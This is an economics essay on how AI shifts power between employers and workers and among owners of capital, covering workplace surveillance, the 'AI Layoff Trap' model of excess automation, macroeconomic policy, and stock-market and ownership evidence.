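AI can change the balance of power without replacing anyone. Better monitoring, for instance, reduces the premium an employer has to pay to discourage slacking. Suppose a worker who slacks for a week saves effort worth $50, and the manager notices one time in ten. The job then has to be worth at least $500 more to the worker than the next best one. If software detects slacking half the time, a premium of $100 is enough. The employer can then get the same effort from the same people for less money, and the workers lose most of their premium.

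Electronic monitoring of workers is already common. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 69% of American workers reported being monitored electronically in some way and 37% reported that their productivity was monitored. About 40% received schedules or tasks at least partly from automated systems. In a separate OECD survey, 90% of American managers reported using software to monitor workers, a far higher share than in France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Spain. Some of this monitoring is benign. Trucking companies, for example, use cameras to check whether drivers are watching the road.

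Monitoring is so common in the United States possibly because unions there represent few workers, but American union members were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) also found more digital monitoring in European workplaces with employee representation. Employers may monitor organised workers more closely, or union members may know more about the monitoring because many of their contracts require employers to disclose it.

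Evidence about motive is clearer when an employer uses these tools during an organising campaign. According to surveys of union organisers cited by Equitable Growth, employers used such tools to discourage organising in 14% of private-sector union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 142 documents about campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and finds that all three employers used technology to watch organisers, keep workers apart, spread anti-union messages and get round strikes. When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in 2024, a dean suggested that teaching staff could use generative AI to give students feedback. The university denied that AI could replace its teaching assistants.

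Reiber and colleagues chose these campaigns because earlier reports had described technology playing a large part in them, so the study can't show how common the tactics are. They didn't seek employers' accounts, and Reiber had helped to organise the Boston University campaign. The study is still good evidence that some employers use digital tools against unions, but not that they bought the tools for that purpose, since software that tracks warehouse workers also helps to run a warehouse.

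Automation can shrink unions even if no employer intends it to. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automation Risk on Union Membership*, Kim (2025) estimated that one more robot per hundred workers lowered union membership in American industries by 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points between 2004 and 2021. Employers might have bought more robots where unions were already declining, so Kim used robot adoption in Europe to predict which American industries would automate. One explanation is that strikes cost employers less when robots can keep production going.

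Some unions have negotiated limits. In Equitable Growth's early 2025 survey of 1,634 union members, 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, most often a duty to notify workers. More than 40% weren't sure what their contract said. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, the journalists' union NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Reporters at Politico used their contract to take management to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools, and management withdrew the tools. ZeniMax, a video game company, must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI.

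Axios also reports that unions represent 4.4% of American workers in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. AI now writes much of the code that programmers used to write, but so few of them are in unions that a wish to break unions can't explain most of its use in software. Employers might still want more power over programmers whose scarce skills let them bargain individually. But those programmers were also expensive, so a wish to cut costs would explain the same choice.

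### Would other owners choose differently?

If owners deploy AI to gain power over workers, worker-owned firms should use it differently. For example, a worker might earn 30 in a job that a machine could do for 25, and be able to earn only 20 elsewhere. An investor-owned firm would gain 5 by buying the machine. In a cooperative, the worker is also an owner, and the members together would lose 5 because the worker's pay would fall by 10, so they should keep the worker. If the machine cost 18, the cooperative would save 12 and could compensate the worker for the lost pay. Ownership should therefore matter most for machines that save little money.

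There is little evidence on how cooperatives use AI. Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, found that when prices fell, plywood cooperatives in the American Pacific Northwest tended to cut members' pay, whereas conventional mills cut jobs. This suggests that worker-owners try to protect employment, though they aren't necessarily hostile to automation. Several cooperatives in Spain's Mondragon group make automated machine tools, but selling these to other firms is weak evidence of whether members would automate their own jobs.

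Germany offers a better test of what happens when workers share control. Its law generally gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of stock corporations. In August 1994 a reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep their worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations formed just before and after the change. Those with worker directors had more capital per worker, and they didn't pay higher wages for similar work.

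This is the opposite of what the hold-up problem would imply, and it suggests that firms invest in machinery even when workers have a say in decisions. But worker directors with a third of the seats can be outvoted, and a firm's capital includes buildings and tools that help workers as well as machines that replace them.

Public bodies have no shareholders and few rivals, but their budgets can still put them under pressure to save labour. In January 2025 the British government estimated that fuller use of digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. However, a government that bargains with public-sector unions might also want to weaken them.

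An interest in controlling workers doesn't depend on private ownership either. Lenin denounced Taylor's scientific management as enslavement in 1914, but in 1918 he urged Soviet industry to adopt its useful parts. Soviet enterprises nevertheless tended to keep more workers than they needed, because managers had to meet output targets and overstaffing seldom put an enterprise at risk of bankruptcy. Managers therefore had little incentive to replace workers, which fits the competition account, though a planned economy differed from a market one in many other ways.

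### What executives say

Executives usually tell researchers that they adopt AI for efficiency. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 80% of respondents said efficiency was an objective of their companies' AI work, and the companies that gained most from AI often aimed for growth or innovation as well. "Efficiency" could mean replacing staff, getting more work out of them or holding down their pay, so the answer is compatible with every account of why firms adopt AI.

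Layoff announcements don't clearly show why firms adopt AI either. *AI Drives 1 in 5 October Layoffs as Firms Cut Costs* (2025) reports that US employers attributed about 20% of the job cuts they announced in October 2025 to AI and 33% to cost-cutting. A firm that replaces people with cheaper software could choose either label. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), who surveyed about 1,000 executives for Harvard Business Review, found that companies were cutting staff mostly because of what they expected AI to do, not what it was already doing. Axios describes companies using AI as a pretext for layoffs that please Wall Street. Such layoffs may still serve owners at workers' expense, but they aren't evidence about why firms deploy AI.

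Executives also have good reason not to admit that they want workers to have less power. American law forbids employers to retaliate against staff for organising, so an admission could be used against them in court. Survey researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many executives have this motive without learning which ones. They would give half of the executives a list of four ordinary reasons for adopting AI and ask only how many apply. The other half would get the same list plus a fifth reason, "to reduce our dependence on staff who might strike or demand higher pay". If the first group chose 2.1 reasons on average and the second chose 2.4, about 30% of executives would have that motive.

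## Can competition make firms automate more than owners as a group would want?

In theory, competition can lead firms to automate more than is good for their owners as a group. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms. Economists call the other firms' loss a demand externality. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas show how it could cause this excess automation. If they are right, some of what looks like an attack by owners on workers also harms other owners.

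### How the trap works

The model has *N* identical firms in one sector. A task costs *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the sector's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of the lost income from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore takes

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

out of the sector's sales. The firms share sales equally, so the one that automates the task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss.

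Firms automate the easy tasks first. Once a firm has automated a fraction *α* of its tasks, adapting AI to the next one costs *kα*, where *k* measures how fast the difficulty rises. The firm stops when the saving on the next task only just covers this cost and the firm's own lost sales, which happens at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at

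*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms (*w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3, *k* = 1). Suppose a task costs $1,000 in wages or $300 with AI, so a firm saves $700 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers $300 of the lost wages elsewhere and is $700 poorer. The worker would have spent half of that $700 in the sector, so the seven firms together lose $350 in sales, but the firm that automated the task loses only $50 of this. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although the owners together would do best at 35%.

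The table shows what happens for every $1,000 that firms used to pay in wages. Workers' income includes what displaced workers earn or receive elsewhere.

| Tasks automated | Workers' income | Owners' gain compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $0 |
| 35% (best for owners together) | $755 | $61 |
| 65% (what competing firms choose) | $545 | $16 |

At 65%, firms save $455 in labour costs, but they lose $228 in sales and spend $211 on adapting AI to their tasks.

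Understanding the problem doesn't help the firms, because 65% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. If all seven agreed to stop at 35%, a firm that broke the agreement while the others kept to it would gain $106 instead of $61. A pact among only four firms has the same weakness, since its members would stop at 50% and gain $28 each, while the three outsiders would go on to 65% and gain $46 each.

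More competitors make the excess automation larger, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. With these numbers, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks and two rivals would automate 52.5%. Adding firms beyond the seventh makes little difference, since even an unlimited number would automate only 70%.

### A conflict between classes and a conflict among owners

The table shows two conflicts, one between owners and workers and one among firms. As automation rises from zero to 35%, owners gain $61 and workers lose $245. From 35% to 65%, competition among firms hurts both groups, as owners lose $45 of that gain and workers lose another $210. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't divide the result this way. They emphasise that excessive automation isn't a transfer from workers to owners, which is true between 35% and 65% but not below 35%. Going from no automation to 65%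 still leaves owners slightly better off and workers much worse off.

Automation can also leave owners worse off than if no firm had automated. The clearest case is when adapting AI costs nothing and the saving on a task, *s*, is smaller than the sales lost by automating it, *ℓ*. Suppose AI costs $700 instead of $300. Automating a task then saves $300 but costs the sector $350 in sales. The firm that automates it bears only $50 of that loss, so all seven firms automate everything and end up $50 worse off per task. When adapting AI does cost something, owners can lose even if *s* is larger than *ℓ*. In the original example, raising the price of AI from $300 to $400 turns their $16 gain into a $14 loss.

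Cheaper AI has the opposite effect. At $100 a task, firms would automate 85% of tasks, while owners as a group would want 55%. The gap is still 30 points, but the share of tasks that owners want automated and workers don't has grown from 35 points to 55. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the model therefore looks more like a conflict between classes.

Cheaper AI increases automation but not the excess automation that competition causes, whereas more capable AI does increase that excess. This qualifies Tsoukalas's remark, in a university press release carried by TMCnet as *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap" That Harms Both Workers* (2026), that the pull to keep cutting "only grows stronger as AI gets cheaper and more capable". If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates faster than its rivals also takes some of their customers. Every firm tries to do this, so their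 gains cancel out, though buyers get more for their money.

### Would sharing the profits help?

If displaced workers owned shares in the firms, they would get some of the savings back and spend part of them in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this reduces automation surprisingly little. With a fraction *ε* of profits going to workers, each firm behaves as if the number of firms were

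*N* − *λε*(*N* − 1)

When workers receive all the profits (*ε* = 1), the seven firms behave like four, and automation falls only from 65% to about 61%. No firm would share its profits to raise demand, since each dollar it gave to workers would bring back about seven cents in sales.

The effect is small because the firms still maximise profit and ignore the wages that displaced workers lose. On the same numbers, workers who ran a firm to maximise their total income would automate nothing, because each automated task would save $700 but cost them $700 in lost earnings, plus any lost sales. Giving workers a share of the profits therefore reduces automation much less than giving them a say in the decision, at least when their other job prospects are this poor.

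A universal basic income also doesn't change how much firms automate, because it raises their sales by the same amount whether they automate or not. A tax on profits takes the same fraction from every option, so the most profitable one stays the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that automating it costs other firms. In the example the tax is $300, which doubles the price of AI to $600 and cuts automation to 35%.

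Owners might agree with workers that firms automate too much and still oppose the tax, depending on who gets the revenue. If the government returned it to the firms, owners would gain the full $61 per $1,000 of former wages. If it gave the money to workers, who spend half their income in the sector, owners would gain only about $9, less than the $16 they get without a tax.

In the model, retraining or wage insurance that fully replaced displaced workers' income would bring *ℓ* to zero and remove the excess, as the tax would. According to an early version of the abstract, "only" the tax could solve the problem. By August 2026 the abstract no longer included that word and described a "transitioning economy".

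### Marx, Keynes and Kalecki

John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, calls the model "just Marx's concept of coercive competition put in the language of conventional economics". Firms adopt AI to avoid falling behind, and together they undermine the market they all depend on. Ganz adds that the mechanism is closer to one that worried John Maynard Keynes. A single employer can lower its costs by cutting wages, but when all employers cut wages, customers have less to spend and sales fall.

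Marx's shirt maker loses money by keeping the old method. Firms in the basic version of the Layoff Trap are under less pressure to automate. They share sales equally however much they automate, so a firm that refuses gives up a saving but loses no customers to its rivals. Marx's argument fits the extension in which AI raises output per task and firms that automate more take business from the rest.

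Ganz also draws on the economist James Crotty, who combined Marx's account of competition with Keynes's emphasis on uncertainty. Under what Crotty calls "competitively coerced investment", a firm may suspect that a technology is overhyped and still spend heavily on it, because holding back would be more dangerous if its rivals turned out to be right. This could explain spending on AI that never pays off. The Layoff Trap can't explain such spending, because it assumes that firms know exactly what AI costs and saves. Ganz thinks a tax wouldn't go far enough and wants society to coordinate investment. The model doesn't settle whether that would work better, since a planner would also have to know which tasks were worth automating.

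The Polish economist Michał Kalecki had already separated what is good for one owner from what is good for all of them. Suppose workers spend everything they earn, and leave out government and foreign trade. Total income consists of wages and profits, while total spending consists of workers' consumption, owners' consumption and investment. Wages equal workers' consumption, so

profits = owners' consumption + investment

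One employer can raise its profits by cutting its wage bill. If all employers do so and owners spend no more than before, output falls and owners as a group gain nothing, because total profits stay the same. Suppose wages are 60 and owners spend 40, so output is 100 and the labour share is 60%. Automation then lowers the labour share to 57%. If owners still spend 40, profits are still 40. Those profits are now 43% of output, so output falls to about 93 and workers' income falls from 60 to 53.

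Kalecki also argued, in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), that business leaders would resist a government commitment to keep everyone in work even though it would raise their profits. Workers would fear dismissal less if jobs were easy to find, and he thought business leaders valued "discipline in the factories" more than the extra profit.

That argument could overturn the Layoff Trap's conclusion about owners. Suppose each displaced worker makes the rest of the workforce more compliant, and this is worth $350 to owners as a group. That would cancel the $350 of lost sales, so owners would jointly want 70% of tasks automated, the same share each firm would choose alone. If compliance were worth more, competing firms would automate less than owners jointly want, because each firm would get only a seventh of the benefit. Nobody has measured what such compliance is worth to owners,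 so the claim that they would jointly prefer less automation holds only if they care mainly about profit.

### Does the lost spending come back?

The trap depends on the sector losing displaced workers' spending. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, an essay on the model, objects that the model has a single closed sector with identical firms, treats the cost of AI as fixed and known, and initially assumes that owners spend none of their profits.

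A more basic objection is that the money a firm saves doesn't vanish. According to Finviz, Gerard MacDonell, founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, makes this point against a Citrini Research essay that describes a similar spiral of layoffs and falling demand. He argues that production generates income, which "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it". *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues that spending by people whom AI makes rich creates whole new service industries.

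Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examined what happens if owners spend some of their profits in the sector. If they spend half, firms automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. This is still more than owners as a group would want, because each firm gets back only part of the spending that its own automation removes. But the calculation leaves out the money firms pay for AI. At 65% automation, they pay $195 for every $1,000 of former wages, about twelve times the $16 that their owners gain. That money goes to AI suppliers, whose staff and shareholders also spend money. If much of it is profit, owners of capital as a whole could do well even when the firms that use AI do not.

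The outcome therefore depends on who receives the money and where they spend it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region whose firms can use AI to replace workers or to assist them. If the firms' owners live elsewhere, the payroll that automation saves leaves the region as dividends. If they live there and spend as workers do, the saved payroll moves from some residents to others, and the region loses only the extra payments to the AI supplier. For the whole economy, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that higher demand can offset most of the loss to exposed workers. But because a few people own most of the shares, only a limited part of the income from AI turns into consumption.

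MacDonell's principle is sound as accounting, but it doesn't guarantee enough demand. Income that owners save becomes someone else's sales only if somebody borrows or invests it. This happens easily during an investment boom, when rising share prices can also encourage shareholders to spend more. *AI briefing*, written by Bivens for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, says hopes for AI are supporting American consumption by raising share prices. That support could disappear if share prices fell.

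Exports weaken the trap for a different reason. A factory that sells abroad loses hardly any customers when its local workers become poorer. The same is true of most individual industries, since bank clerks, for example, spend very little of their salaries on banking. If workers spend 5% of their income in the sector instead of 50%, firms automate 69.5% of tasks, while the best level for owners as a group is 66.5%. The excess shrinks to 3 percentage points, and the remaining conflict over automation is overwhelmingly between that industry's owners and its workers.

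According to TMCnet, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard their single sector as a cautious simplification, since layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in every other. That is right about the total damage, but spreading the losses across industries makes the link with competition much weaker. If the clerk spends less at supermarkets and on rent, a monopoly bank would ignore that loss just as a small bank does. The seven-firm case doesn't describe a single industry well, because *λ* is usually small there, or a national economy, because *N* runs into the thousands.

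Displaced workers could also push wages down. Suppose the wage for a task drops from $1,000 to $800. Firms then automate 46% of tasks, though owners as a group would prefer 22% at that wage. More people keep their jobs than when wages held steady and firms automated 65%, but workers' total income is almost the same, at $542, so their spending does not recover.

### What a central bank could do

Governments and central banks would probably respond to a fall in spending. Fornaro and Wolf model the same externality in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), in which each firm automates to raise its own sales and thereby lowers other firms' sales. In their main example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and would allow output to grow by 10%. If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output instead falls by about 7% and workers' consumption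 by about 12%, while capitalists' consumption stays the same.

These numbers match those in the illustration of Kalecki's equation because workers again spend everything they earn and capitalists' total spending happens not to change. Automation may reduce individual firms' sales, but capitalists' total profits do not fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that both sides lose from excessive automation is therefore less general than it sounds.

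If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the result is a boom instead of a slump. Output eventually rises by 10%. Workers' share of it falls from 60% to 57%, but their income still ends up about 4.5% higher. Their consumption falls at first, because firms need time to build the capital that makes the new methods productive.

Fornaro and Wolf identify two obstacles to this policy. Early on, firms want less labour, so keeping everyone employed requires wages to fall relative to prices. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so inflation has to rise instead, which central banks are supposed to prevent. Later, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate that full employment requires, possibly below zero, where central banks have little room to act. Subsidising employment would help with both problems by making labour cheaper and raising workers' incomes. Capitalists pay for the subsidy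 in the model, so they may not welcome it. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting a slump.

A policy could succeed without reducing automation. If the government or central bank replaced every dollar of lost sales in the seven-firm example, *ℓ* would be zero for the owners. Each firm would automate 70% of its tasks, which is also the share the owners would want as a group. This would end the conflict among owners, but owners and workers might still be in conflict, depending on what jobs displaced workers found.

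Those jobs can also reverse the result. If displaced workers recover exactly what they lost, *η* is 1 and firms automate as much as their owners jointly want. If they move to better-paid work, *η* is above 1 and each layoff eventually increases spending. With *η* at 1.2, firms would automate about 71% of tasks while their owners together would prefer 80%, because most of the new spending goes to rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past transitions often led to better jobs in the end and that building data centres is creating skilled work now. But they note that displaced workers in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. They also suspect that AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can. Long-run gains and individual losses can both occur, so the externality may change sign over time.

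### Is there evidence of too much automation?

Nobody has yet observed the trap. TMCnet describes the model as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis", since detecting the effect would take more displacement than has occurred. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Anthropic sells AI and might benefit from reassuring the public, but Bivens, who has no such interest, also saw little evidence of large-scale displacement.

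Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, for instance in customer support, software services or banks' back offices. They reason that a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. This test could miss excessive automation or signal it wrongly. In their example, profits rise slightly even though firms have automated far too much, so ANZ's higher profit in the year of its job cuts doesn't count against their argument. Profits can also shrink without any loss of demand, because rivals copy the new method and prices fall, as happens to Marx's innovator. A better test would look at sales, since the trap requires customers to spend less because they have lost income, not because prices have fallen.

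Evidence that competition speeds up AI adoption would be relevant, but it would not be enough to show that firms automate more than their owners would jointly want. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite *Forced to Change?* as evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but its main result concerns bad press about how companies treat workers, not how many rivals they have. Even if a better study found that firms in crowded industries adopt AI sooner, the reason might simply be that they are under more pressure to cut costs, and their owners might jointly want the same amount of automation. The model also implies only a small difference beyond about seven firms, which would be hard to detect.

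Large investment funds often hold shares in several competing companies. An investor with equal stakes in all seven firms of the example would want 35% automation, as a monopolist would, so shared ownership should lead firms to automate less. However, Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, argue that common ownership drives automation. One possible reason is that when an employer hires more people, it can push up pay at other firms nearby, which gives an investor who also owns those firms a reason to prefer machines. Shared owners would then choose more automation than rival owners do, because they gain more from holding wages down than they lose in sales.

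## Do the owners of capital share one interest in AI?

Most owners would like to pay less for labour, and AI may help them do it. But AI also costs money, which goes to other owners. When a bank replaces a clerk with a chatbot, the bank's shareholders may share the clerk's old wage with the company that developed the chatbot, the owner of the data centre that runs it and the maker of the data centre's chips. If customers then find they can get the same service from the chatbot without the bank, the bank's shareholders lose too.

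| Type of owner | Gains when | Loses when |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | AI companies race to expand | AI needs fewer or cheaper chips |
| Data-centre owners | AI companies rent a lot of computing power | Chips are expensive or customers run out of money |
| AI developers | Customers pay high prices for models | Rivals offer similar models for less |
| Firms that adopt AI | Models are cheap and cut costs | Their rivals do the same and prices fall |
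| Firms whose products AI can replace | Customers still want something AI can't do | Customers use AI instead |
| Holders of copyrights and data | AI developers have to pay for material | Courts let developers use it for free |

### Profits, losses and lawsuits

Chipmakers have had the clearest gains. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made a profit of $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its profit was about twice that of a year earlier, and it paid shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so what it sold for $100 cost about $25 to produce. Most of the buyers are other companies, so cheaper chips would move income from Nvidia's owners to the owners of those companies.

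Data-centre owners are spending heavily on AI chips. Google expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, about double its 2025 figure, and Amazon about $200 billion, according to Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. Long contracts pass some of the risk on to AI developers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade, and it must pay roughly 80% of this even if it doesn't need the capacity, according to Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). If demand for AI disappoints, Anthropic's shareholders will lose money before the owners of the data centres it rents do.

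The owners of AI developers have grown rich mainly on expected profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. By May 2026 its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year and investors valued it at $965 billion. Peterson calculates that Anthropic would need annual revenue of between $386 billion and $1.47 trillion in ten years to justify that valuation, depending on its profit margin and the return investors require. Much of that money would have to come from the firms that adopt AI.

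It is less clear whether adopters are gaining. Yu and colleagues used a language model to read the annual reports of large American companies in the S&P 500 and score how far each had built AI into its business. In 2025, 21% were using AI in production or had integrated it deeply, up from 5% in 2022. Technology firms with the deepest adoption had an average profit margin of 17.4%, compared with 14.4% for those with no adoption and 12.4% for those still adding AI to particular products. But deep adopters didn't bring in more revenue per employee.

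Suppose two firms each bring in $500,000 per employee, and one has a margin of 17.4% and the other 14.4%. The first makes $15,000 more profit per employee, so it must be paying that much less to someone. If it is paying its staff less, the distribution claim is right about that firm, but it could instead be paying less to suppliers, lenders or the tax authorities. Firms with high margins may also have more to spend on AI. Yu and colleagues present these results as descriptions, not as effects of AI.

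Big firms seem to gain more from AI than small ones. Larger technology firms adopt AI more deeply, though Yu and colleagues found no such pattern in other industries. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) cites a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. Those gains went mainly to larger firms, and their industries became more concentrated. A small firm may therefore lose business, hurting both its owner and its employees, while a large competitor hires.

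Some firms sell what AI now provides directly. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists several, including the homework-help company Chegg, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and traditional translation agencies. Chegg's shareholders and workers both lost out. The company sued Google in February 2025, arguing that the AI summaries in Google's search results were taking its visitors. That October, it announced that it would cut about 45% of its staff, blaming AI and lower traffic from Google.

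Holders of copyrights have fought AI developers in court, with mixed results. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, without paying the authors again, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. In January 2026 music publishers including Universal and Concord sued the company over more than 20,000 songs, seeking damages that could exceed $3 billion. Copyright doesn't fit neatly on either side of a class divide, because many of its owners are writers and musicians who live off their own work.

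### Share prices after AI releases

Share prices are a quicker test, since they reflect what investors expect each company to earn. If AI mainly helps owners against workers, a better or cheaper model should raise the share prices of most companies that employ people. If owners gain at one another's expense, it should raise some share prices and lower others.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared share prices after two Chinese companies released models close to the best available. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was far cheaper than its American rivals and had reportedly cost little to train. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cost much more to use.

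| | After DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | After Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

After R1, investors worried that AI would need fewer chips, and most of the losses were at companies that supply computing power. Nvidia made up 6% to 7% of the S&P 500 at the time, so its fall accounts for about 1.1 points of the index's 1.5% drop. After Kimi K3, Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sell similar models, lost the most. Tencent also develops models but has many other businesses, and its share price hardly changed.

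These patterns fit rivalry between owners, but two episodes are not much evidence. Both came while companies were reporting earnings, and the second coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore doesn't treat the price changes as effects of the releases.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 releases by leading developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured each company's exposure by how closely its shares had recently moved with growth in AI use. In the five trading days after a release, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. After they adjusted for other known patterns in share prices, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Companies in the same industry could be at opposite ends of the exposure ranking.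 The data-storage company Western Digital was among the most positively exposed, and the chipmaker AMD was among the most negatively exposed.

In weeks without a major release, the least exposed shares roughly matched the return on safe investments, and the most exposed beat it by about 0.4% a week. The gap between the two groups looks more like an uneven distribution of gains than a transfer from one set of owners to another.

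The best stock-market evidence for a class explanation comes from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies whose workers did more tasks that generative AI could perform gained about 5% relative to companies whose workers did fewer, according to research that Borri and colleagues cite. Schubert et al. (2025) attribute the gain mainly to jobs whose core tasks AI could do. Shareholders apparently expected to profit most where workers looked easiest to replace.

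By early 2026, some investors had become less confident that owners would keep the savings from replacing workers with AI. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a document and pays the translator $60. If AI does the translator's job for $5, the agency's margin rises from $40 to $95. But the customer can also buy the AI, and may stop paying the agency. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Threat to Entire Firms Is Driving the New Scare Trade* (2026) described a new fear that AI would replace whole businesses as well as their employees. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that most people had assumed higher productivity and lower labour costs would raise the value of such firms.

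Prices in that sell-off reflected fears as well as facts. According to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026), investors treated new products from Anthropic as threats to the survival of software and cybersecurity firms, but Citrini Research's essay about a hypothetical spiral of layoffs also caused shares to fall sharply. The link with replaceable workers has weakened too. Borri and colleagues found that measures of how well AI can do each occupation's tasks explained less than 2% of the differences in how the stock market linked occupations to AI.

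### AI investment against other investment

AI companies also compete with the rest of the economy for money. Krugman's *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) argues that they crowd out other investment mainly because their borrowing has pushed up interest rates. Higher rates deter data-centre builders less than they deter investors in buildings that last for decades, because most of the money for a data centre goes on chips that lose value within a few years. Data centres have also driven up the price of memory chips, which hurts makers of cars and computers.

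The effect on workers could be large. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a typical large data centre costs $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman estimates that planned spending on data centres through 2032 will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would in other industries, though this doesn't mean that ten million people will be out of work.

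That estimate assumes that the money would otherwise have gone into ordinary American investment, but a boom doesn't have to displace other investment. During the technology boom of the 1990s, foreign investors supplied much of the money and other investment rose too. If Krugman is right about the present boom, though, a housebuilder and a construction worker both have reason to resent it, while lenders benefit from the higher interest rates.

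### Who owns the shares?

Conflicts between companies matter less to investors who own shares in many of them. Someone with an S&P 500 fund owns Nvidia, the companies that buy its chips and some of the companies that AI might ruin. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that investors buy AI shares partly as insurance, since those shares should do well if AI destroys the investors' other income. Households that can't insure themselves this way might reasonably want to block AI, even if they expected it to do more good than harm.

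Most American families own some shares, but ownership is concentrated among the richest. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey found that 58% of families held shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts. In 2025, the richest tenth of households held about 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households owned outside workplace pensions, and the poorer half held about 1%. Pensions spread ownership more widely. Rosenthal and Burke of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimated that retirement accounts and pension funds held about 30% of American company shares in 2019, and foreign investors held about 40%.

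A worker with a pension owns some capital, but usually too little to gain from a falling labour share. Suppose labour receives 60% of national income and capital 40%, and AI moves one percentage point of the total from labour to capital. Wages fall by 1/60, or about 1.7%, and income from capital rises by 1/40, or 2.5%. A worker who earns $60,000 and whose pension savings earn $2,000 a year loses $1,000 in wages and gains $50 from the savings. An executive with a salary of $300,000 and $200,000 a year from shares breaks even, losing $5,000 in salary and gaining $5,000 from the shares. If these percentage changes apply equally to everyone, a person gains only if less than 60% of their income comes from labour.

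Large owners of capital are increasingly also high earners. Yonatan Berman and Branko Milanovic, economists who study inequality, call this overlap "homoploutia", from Greek words for "same" and "wealth". In 1985, about 17% of Americans in the top tenth by income from capital were also in the top tenth by income from work. By 2018 the figure was about 30%. It would be 10% if the two kinds of income were unrelated and 100% if the two groups were identical.

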